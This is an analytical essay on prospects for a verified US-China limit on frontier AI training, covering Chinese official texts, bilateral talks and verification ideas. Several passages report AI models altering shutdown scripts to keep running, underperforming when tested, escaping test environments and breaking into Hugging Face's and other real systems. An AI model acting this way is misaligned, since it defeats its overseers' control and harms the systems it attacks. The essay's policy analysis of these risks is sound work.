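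Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster legislation on both research and use. He also wants more Chinese research into the foundations of AI, including chips and software. Internationally, he calls for open rules and an end to technological barriers. He doesn't propose slowing anything down or mention the American calls to do so.

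His ministry has had similar worries since at least 2023, when it published a list of AI risks that included data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military, as Cai reported for the *South China Morning Post*. The newer essay is more detailed and names particular American models, but most of its concerns resemble those on the 2023 list.

### Uncontrolled AI or hostile users

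The Party's treatment of powerful companies gives some support to the argument from regime stability. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, a huge financial technology firm, from listing on the stock market two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of the industry. These decisions destroyed a lot of wealth, so the leadership will sometimes give up growth to keep control. If it believed that a Chinese laboratory was about to build something uncontrollable, it could probably shut the laboratory down within days.

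However, the Party stopped Ant Group without foreign help or verification. A government that can halt its own laboratories whenever it likes has little need of a treaty to restrain them, but it can't halt American development. The Party's fear of uncontrolled AI therefore leads to a verified deal only if its leaders believe that an American model could escape and harm China, that Washington would keep its word, and that the deal's benefits justify accepting inspections.

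Chen's essay suggests that admitting foreign inspectors would be a serious security concern for China. He worries about foreign intelligence agencies collecting key national data and trade secrets, and a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre would have the right to ask for some of both. His ministry is responsible for catching spies, so it would probably have a say in who could enter and what they could see. The ministry might see an inspection team as a means of the intelligence collection he warns about.

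These two fears have opposite effects in the model of cheating discussed earlier, whose starting case needed a 50% chance of detection to deter a cheater. If fear of losing control cuts the gain from cheating from 100 to 60, the chance needed falls to 33%. But if foreign inspectors also lower the value of compliance from 20 to −10, through lost secrecy and political discomfort, it rises to 58%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a party obsessed with control could be harder to bring into a verified deal than a more relaxed government.

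A limit might also weaken one of the Party's own tools. Cowhig's introduction to his English translation of the essay (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026) describes China's "AI Plus" strategy for spreading AI through the economy and government. One branch of the strategy covers public safety, law enforcement and the management of cyberspace. A leadership that uses AI to watch for unrest may conclude that political security requires better Chinese AI.

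Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads Chen in much this way, arguing that the Party worries most about keeping its hold on the political process. Chen's essay fits that account much better than the idea that China's leaders fear rogue machines. But Chen is a security minister writing about threats from enemies, and other parts of the Chinese state have written a good deal about AI that no enemy controls.

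### How seriously officials take loss of control

The best evidence is a series of three documents called the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee drew up under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the first two. In version 1.0, from September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that such behaviour might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this meant guarding against threats to human survival.

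The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September, the day after Chen's essay. Its preface says AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself, as models optimise their own learning and improve recursively. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Two years earlier, the committee had treated loss of control as something that might happen one day. The new preface describes the beginning of the process in the present tense, in terms close to Amodei's.

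TC260 also describes behaviour that alarms Western researchers. It cites industry reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately did badly on tests when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. It understands the technical case for worry, including the problem with tests that makes a limit on capabilities so hard to check.

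The same document's statement of principles calls for research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, but makes promoting innovation the "first priority". The framework is guidance and has no legal force (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). More than half of the document's pages are an English version, so the committee was also writing for foreigners.

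At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control and that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), an official commentary on the speech, adds that keeping AI trustworthy doesn't mean shackling development. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, was still repeating his call for risk awareness on 1 December. Officials can safely repeat phrases that Xi has used, and several have used his language to argue for stricter rules.

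Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In *AI越界警示* (2026), an October article for a newspaper of the Xinhua news agency, Hu reports that the institute ran its own tests and found that some frontier models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions. The tests matter because they let a Chinese state institute judge what the models do without relying on American companies' reports. Hu says the incidents so far don't prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it is conscious. But Hu thinks there is still time to act before the risk spreads, and wants independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and clear responsibility for high-risk training.

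Some Chinese academics go further. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. That year he also signed a statement, drafted at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Xue advises the government, so officials have certainly heard the argument about self-improving models, but there is no public evidence of how much weight they give it.

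The term "loss of control" can mislead a foreign reader, though. Chinese writers have no settled definition of it and tend to use it for any situation in which control falls short, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside software vulnerabilities. That risk would include an agent deleting the wrong files. Because the term can mean anything from a faulty office assistant to AI ending human rule, how often officials use it is little evidence of which they mean.

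Brian Tse, whose Beijing consultancy Concordia AI works on AI safety, said in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box", which makes it a hugely useful technology that regulation can manage. He added that recent incidents and the automation of AI research had made the dangers a higher priority. AFP also found support for tight regulation among people it met in Shanghai, but a few street interviews don't reliably measure Chinese public opinion, which would have only a modest effect on a decision about limits on AI training.

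These texts are strong evidence that Chinese officials have thought about losing control of AI and do not regard it as an American fantasy. The texts support domestic rules much more directly than a limit on training.

### Growth, the army and catching up

Chen's figures show how much China's economy already depends on AI. By June 2026, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products, and Chinese models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, far more than anyone reads in a day, so businesses and automated agents must account for most of the tokens.

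If the average model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter, then 140 trillion tokens a day take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^27 over ninety days. The average size is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of several. By this estimate, ordinary Chinese use of AI takes roughly as much computation in ninety days as the 10^27 FLOP training run used as an example earlier. A treaty that restricted inference to stop developers from hiding reinforcement learning in it would directly restrict this use.

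A cap on training alone would hurt much less. Xi told officials at a Politburo study session in April 2025 to put applications first (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). Factories, hospitals and local governments could spend years putting existing models to use. American companies have staked far more on the next model being much better than the last. If Chinese leaders see AI as a technology to be used throughout the economy, like electricity, a pause in frontier training should hurt them less than it hurts OpenAI. This may be the best economic argument for expecting China to accept one.

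But at the same session Xi also called for self-reliance and for mobilising the whole nation's resources behind AI, which counts against that argument. Chen describes AI as the main arena of technological competition, in which a country must seize the initiative. That aim is compatible with a cap that lets China catch up, but not with a freeze that keeps it behind.

Military use is a harder obstacle to overcome. Chen's sixth point is that whoever can see, judge and strike more precisely with algorithms will hold the initiative in war. He had argued this at greater length in April in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, where he called military AI a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with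 military AI and avoid an arms race. A country can fear an arms race and still try not to lose it, but an army that expects algorithms to decide battles will resist any inspection of its computers. The likely compromise is to exempt military systems, which would make military data centres a convenient place for a covert project.

The Chinese laboratories have not asked for a slowdown either. Liang Wenfeng has long described human-level AI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Puel notes that when the heads of American laboratories called for restraint in September 2026, their Chinese counterparts kept quiet. Their silence doesn't necessarily mean they are unconcerned. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that the two countries worry about many of the same AI risks, but that these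 don't "go viral in public in China". A Chinese executive who shared Amodei's fears would have good reasons not to voice them publicly.

Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall a model once it is released this way, and users can strip out its safeguards, as TC260 acknowledges. According to Martin, analysts see open release partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and shape standards abroad. A deal that restricted it would therefore require China to give up one of its best ways to win customers and influence while it is short of chips.

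### Why Beijing rejected the slowdown

In addition to the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering", Chinese state media accused Amodei of following a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) noted that the timing looked odd, because within about two days the Chinese state had both warned of grave dangers from AI and dismissed a plan to reduce them.

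The rejection is easier to understand given that Amodei wanted tighter chip controls as well as China's cooperation. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worries "security" could become a tool for restricting its technology. In July, Xi similarly urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. TC260's Framework 3.0 even classes export controls like those Amodei supports as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

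So the ministry's answer is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to an equal limit that came with some easing of chip restrictions. Nobody has made that offer. But Beijing could easily have said in public that it would consider a fair slowdown, and it did not. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. His account of the Chinese position may be self-serving, though no public statement by the Chinese government contradicts it.

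Chinese writers drew a different lesson from the incidents that frightened Amodei. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's engineers turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate the attack because safeguards made American models less useful for the work. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), a *People's Daily* commentary, took the episode as proof that governance was lagging behind the technology and as an argument for open models, which let more people look for hidden dangers. That argument is fair as a point about defence but much less convincing as an answer to models that break out of tests, because an open model can break out too.

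Singer tied a change in Beijing's position to evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese companies' own models. Some weaker evidence has already appeared. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The foreign ministry still dismissed the slowdown a month later. Evading test restrictions is far from a catastrophe, and a British finding may carry less weight in Beijing than one from a Chinese institute.

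Singer's condition also creates a timing problem. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, the most alarming behaviour would normally appear in them that much later. If the timetable in Amodei's September warning is right, Beijing could become willing to talk just after talks were most needed. American companies could shorten the delay by giving Chinese researchers enough detail about dangerous incidents to reproduce them, but a full account of how a model broke into a computer system would also serve as instructions for repeating the break-in.

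### The route China prefers

China promotes an international system in which it has many partners, rather than a bargain between two rivals. It does this mainly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it founded in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. TC260 describes the organisation as an authoritative and open platform for coordinating development strategies, rules and technical standards. The *People's Daily* commentary presents it as a way to make AI safer through openness and cooperation. By mid-September Singapore was considering an invitation to join.

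The programme around it emphasises development. Chinese officials talk about closing the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries and about every country's equal right to develop AI. They point to projects such as an AI weather warning system in Pakistan and farm management in Brazil. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for grading AI risks and speeding up work on safety standards. Most of the countries China hopes to attract have no chips to inspect, and they care more about access to useful AI than about whether anyone trains a model above 10^27 FLOP.

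The new AI organisation could in principle come to police AI as well as spread it. The IAEA's founders gave it both jobs for nuclear technology in 1957, and countries that wanted help with nuclear power accepted inspections in return. But Washington is unlikely to admit inspectors from a body that China leads, so the organisation would be an odd choice to verify limits between China and the United States. It might be more useful as a place to agree on definitions and test methods, which both governments would need before they could agree on inspections.

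China's public texts mostly don't address whether it would accept verification at all. Neither Xi's July speech, as Xinhua presents it, nor Chen's remedies include foreign checks on training. The principles in Framework 3.0 also leave them out and cover international cooperation in general terms. Hu comes closest, suggesting that countries explore joint evaluations of models and align their standards, perhaps through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Like any capability test, a joint evaluation would cover only the models that China chose to submit.

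At home, by contrast, the state assumes that AI companies will be checked. An official at a CAC research institute told CCTV News (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026) that the new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. China already makes public AI services pass a security review and register before launch. It has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic wants, but its regulators could probably get one into any laboratory faster than American regulators could.

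These domestic powers would make it easier for China to carry out an agreement and would give a treaty body records to start from. The records wouldn't reassure Washington by themselves, because they would come from the government under suspicion. The powers also leave a large gap, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt companies that develop models without releasing them. A company could train a powerful model and use it only to build better ones, which is the behaviour that Amodei's waiting period would restrict. The law Chen has called for, which would cover research and development, might close this gap. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up work on broader AI legislation.

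Chip tracking, one possible way to verify a treaty, has already met open hostility in China. In 2025 some American lawmakers proposed putting tracking devices and remote off switches in AI chips. That August, *Fact Check*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, called this a way of turning AI security into a weapon. The CAC had recently summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip. The lawmakers' tracking devices would do much the same job as the location checks that engineers now propose for a treaty. Beijing would presumably feel differently about a device that both sides had designed and that was also installed in American data centres. But a negotiator who started with chip tracking would probably have to spend the early meetings explaining how it differed from the lawmakers' proposal.

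### What public statements can prove

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi and his colleagues say to each other about AI. Their public statements show what officials are allowed to say and what they are supposed to work on. The statements are a weaker guide to what the leaders would give up, because making most of them requires no sacrifice.

When Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control, this is weak evidence that they fear uncontrolled AI enough to accept foreign checks. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that they do. Leaders who felt that way would almost certainly make such a statement, say with a 95% chance. Leaders who didn't would probably make it too, since it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing. If they had an 80% chance of making it, hearing the statement should raise the observer's estimate only from 30% to 34%. Letting foreign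 evaluators test an unreleased model in a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence. If fearful leaders had a 30% chance of allowing this and the others a 3% chance, it would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

The foreign ministry's rejection should be read the same way. Even leaders who privately wanted a deal might have called Amodei's plan fearmongering to avoid looking weak before a summit or to get a better offer. Beijing has sometimes used harsh language as an opening position in a negotiation and sometimes as a sincere rejection.

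A minister who tells other Chinese officials what to worry about is more likely to reveal real priorities than a diplomat who addresses the United Nations, so Chen's essay deserves more weight than the English half of Framework 3.0. But the security reviews and monitoring platform that Chen recommends would probably bring his ministry more work and influence. He also heads the secret police, so the prominence of hostile foreigners in his essay is not very surprising. A standards committee has a similar interest, because it gains when the state decides that AI needs more standards.

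The strongest evidence would be action that requires China to give something up. Beijing could extend its registration system to models that companies keep for internal use, or announce that it is delaying a Chinese model because of how it behaved in tests. It could also take up Hu's proposal and let foreign specialists help test a Chinese model before release. That would be a small step compared with inspecting training runs, but Chen's ministry would have to let the specialists in.

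## What the two governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had announced that it would let the other's specialists test an unreleased model. None of the passages on AI that they published after their summits mentions a limit on training or a way to verify one.

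The talks are still better evidence than speeches, because a commitment that both governments announce has to survive a negotiation first.

### The talks of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the White House and the State Department, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. No second round took place before Biden left office.

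The Chinese delegates had no authority to negotiate, so they could only repeat Beijing's position. In China, the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the security ministry and the army all have a say over AI, and a diplomat can't make commitments for any of them. Beijing also tied the talks to export controls, which the Americans had said in advance they would not negotiate.

The only result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and China had shown no sign of wanting a machine to launch its missiles. The statement shows that the two governments can agree on a principle about AI when neither has to change its plans. Nobody could verify the promise, since a foreign inspector would have to examine the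 system that carries a president's launch order.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. This returned the two countries to roughly their position in November 2023, when they had also agreed to hold such talks.

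Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The American specialists and others in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver. The mood outside the talks was poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed new American sanctions on Chinese companies, as well as charges that prosecutors unsealed 48 hours before Trump landed, accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

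### Washington, September 2026

The two countries' trade negotiators held the first discussion under the new arrangement just before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

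Each government then published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage on AI from each summary. The table compares the two passages.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
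| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Limits on training | None | None |
| Verification | None | None |

The passages match closely in substance, so the officials probably negotiated the wording line by line. The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The White House applies the term to any AI, though it usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a treaty limit on "super intelligence" could be read to cover even a translation app, or only systems that don't exist yet.

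Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Chinese analyst Wang Zichen thought the working-level contacts could make relations more durable.

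Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The preceding summer, for example, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had evaded the restrictions of a British test in August. An American official might consider the Kimi K3 event reportable and the Hugging Face break-in a private matter between companies, while a Chinese official might think the reverse.

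China gave some ground. It had long argued for broad, multilateral rules on AI, while the United States wanted narrow talks on safety. When a foreign reporter asked whether the new mechanism meant China was changing its position, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun didn't answer directly. According to Sputnik, he said that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the Americans. The headline of the Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows how warmly Beijing described the arrangement. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing will accept a small bilateral agreement on American terms, as long as it doesn't restrict what Chinese companies build.

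### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and wanted to keep human judgment in control of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. According to Sputnik, Bessent also said in the speech that the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

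A week later the talks had still not happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account (Xinhua's report, in Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, a working incident channel, training limits or verification.

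The leaders talked about AI in November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government has made public any agreed tests, definition of an incident or date for the next session.

The one new result was the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. He described its scope in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first version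 but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

This is less than officials had hoped for in October, when they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The meeting still went ahead, three days after the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to AI chips, including rented ones, and shortly after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. Asked about the declaration on 16 November, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles but said the two sides were still in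 contact about the summit, Yicai reported. Although export controls had helped stall the talks in 2024, Beijing kept talking in 2026 while Washington tightened them. Beijing has not agreed to negotiate limits under those conditions, however.

### What Washington would have to accept

Trump has given no sign that he would accept limits, though the public debate in America is mostly about whether China would. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, slowing down makes the United States less safe even if China slows down too, because the lead provides the protection.

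A leader who is ahead can reasonably ask why he should stop. The usual answer is that the lead won't help if his own country's laboratories lose control of a model. Trump has said nothing to suggest that he finds this persuasive, and he seems unlikely to accept inspections to enforce a limit he doesn't want.

Trump's advisers object to international oversight in principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A bilateral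 treaty might avoid part of this objection, but inspectors with the right to enter American data centres would still look much like the control Kratsios described, whoever employed them.

The American record on admitting inspectors is mixed. The United States let Soviet inspectors stay beside a missile plant in Utah for years. But when Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. If the United States had similar exceptions in an AI treaty, China would certainly want them too, and either president could then close a suspicious data centre to inspectors. American companies and their cloud customers would probably object to inspections, and Washington could not overrule them as easily as Beijing could overrule Chinese companies.

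Relief from export controls is the most obvious concession Washington could offer, but Beijing wants it before or during talks, whereas American officials see the controls as protection they need in any case. The Shenzhen meeting left disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After returning from the trip, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Washington would therefore gain little by offering more H200s. It might gain more by offering better chips, but those would also make China a stronger competitor and increase the amount of compute that inspectors had to check.

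### Who would negotiate

The shift from diplomats to trade negotiators solved one problem from 2024 by bringing in a Chinese negotiator with far more authority than the official who led the Geneva delegation. Bessent's counterpart, He Lifeng, is a vice-premier and a member of the Party's Politburo who can take a proposal to Xi and come back with an answer.

But neither man's staff specialises in AI. A technical agreement would need experts in training runs, chip security and inspection, who work elsewhere on both sides. In Washington, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, Kratsios' office shapes technology policy, and the intelligence agencies would judge whether China was cheating. Bessent has also publicly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions. He played down their differences after Shenzhen, but a Chinese negotiator could still reasonably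 wonder which of them speaks for the president.

The AI dialogue's link to trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. In September the two leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future depends on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the people responsible for AI will be busy with tariffs, even if neither government formally suspends the dialogue.

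Unofficial talks could supply the missing expertise. For years, scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries have met to discuss AI risks, and one such meeting produced the 2024 Beijing statement against AI that improves itself without human approval. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, so these meetings are a good place to work out what an incident notice should contain or how to test a sensor. But many Americans suspect that some of the Chinese participants work for the intelligence services. The suspicion has some basis, because Chinese scholars often have to report on foreign contacts and a good conversation about AI safety can easily reveal how a laboratory works. It also discourages the most useful engineers from attending, since they could later lose a security clearance over a meeting in Beijing. The spying allegations around Nvidia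 in November 2026 probably added to the distrust, although Bessent said the two leaders didn't discuss them.

### The dispute over distillation

Washington's complaints about distillation make sharing information even harder. Axios reported in May that Kratsios had written a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September 2026, the month of the Washington summit, American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, which China denied.

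The two governments have no agreed way to settle whether Chinese laboratories have distilled American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The American companies have records of the questions sent to their models, but a laboratory can spread its questions over many accounts and go through intermediaries in other countries. Linking the accounts to a particular laboratory therefore takes inference, and linking them to the Chinese state takes more. If the companies showed their evidence, they would reveal how they detect distillation, which would help other laboratories avoid detection. China can't easily prove its innocence without letting foreigners inspect its laboratories' training data.

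Inspectors who checked the transcripts of training runs, as the engineering studies propose, might find outputs from American models in the training data. The dispute therefore gives Washington a reason to want such checks and any guilty laboratory a strong reason to resist them. It already affects even the modest exchange on testing that Bessent described, because an American company that explains in detail how it tests a model for hacking skills also gives a competitor a list of skills to train.

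### One page, or a crisis

Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that Trump and Xi make a deal in a "one-page document". The idea has some merit because both presidents like personal diplomacy, they expected to meet four times in 2026, and a short text leaves officials less to dispute. The presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and by September they had named it and promised an incident channel, which is quick for arms control. Some contributors to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also see an opening for cooperation.

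Everything the two governments have agreed on AI fits on one page. A page is long enough to state a principle, such as a promise not to let AI improve itself without human approval, but too short to include the rules for verifying it. The INF Treaty needed separate documents for its inspections, the destruction of missiles and the list of sites. A one-page deal could still be valuable if it required officials to write similar documents by a certain date. Without that requirement, it would probably end up like the Lima statement.

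*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a more cautious case for optimism. It treats the incident line as a step towards reducing risk and argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. This seems right, if incomplete, because officials who have never spoken to each other will handle an emergency badly.

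Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, thinks it may take a crisis before the two governments cooperate seriously. Cold War history gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that August. But the test ban did not provide for inspections, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988. If an AI crisis worked the same way, the two governments would quickly agree on whatever was easy to check and leave the rest for decades.

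An AI crisis might also make the two governments less willing to cooperate. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, both leaders knew the missiles were Soviet. But if a swarm of AI agents shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing would first have to work out whether an American company had lost control of a model, a criminal had stolen one, or the American government had ordered an attack. If Beijing suspected the American government, it would be unlikely to invite American inspectors.

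### From incident notices to verification

Having a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would need duty officers who have to answer and a written list of what they must report.

However, a system of notices set up to prevent accidents can later help governments run a treaty. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in both capitals for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. Under the INF Treaty, signed three months later, they used these centres to send notifications about missiles and inspections.

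An AI incident notice could work the same way if it included facts the other side could check, such as the model involved, the date, the systems affected and the company's response. Suppose China hid 30% of its reportable incidents at random, and American intelligence independently knew about ten. The chance that China would have reported all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so notices matching all ten would be evidence of honesty. In practice, China would hide the incidents it thought nobody had noticed, which would weaken the evidence. An imperfect comparison would still teach each government how the other reports bad news.

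The notices would provide little information about compliance with training limits, because a laboratory can have a serious incident with a small model or complete an enormous secret training run without one. To make the notices useful for checking limits, the governments would have to add a right to ask follow-up questions, and later a right to send specialists to examine the records of a serious incident. Each addition would give outsiders a little more access, and either government could stop when it had granted as much as it was willing to.

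The planned exchange on testing could also build some of the expertise needed to verify a capability limit. The two countries could turn shared practices into a common test, and one country's specialists could then watch the other run it. If the exchange doesn't go beyond presentations about good practice, it will give inspectors nothing they can use.

The understanding on military decisions is a much less promising starting point for inspections. A drone that waits for a human to approve a strike can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. Proving compliance would mean opening command systems that neither army would show its rival. The promise may still be worth having, because it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to reckless plans.

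Advance notice of large training runs, along the lines Daley has proposed, would help most with training limits. Each government would tell the other the site, starting date and planned FLOP of each run. They could use the incident channel for this without creating a new institution. The recipient could then compare the notice with satellite images. If China declared a ninety-day run of 10^27 FLOP at a site that appeared to draw only 100 megawatts, that would be too little power for the declared run, and American officials could ask China about the discrepancy.
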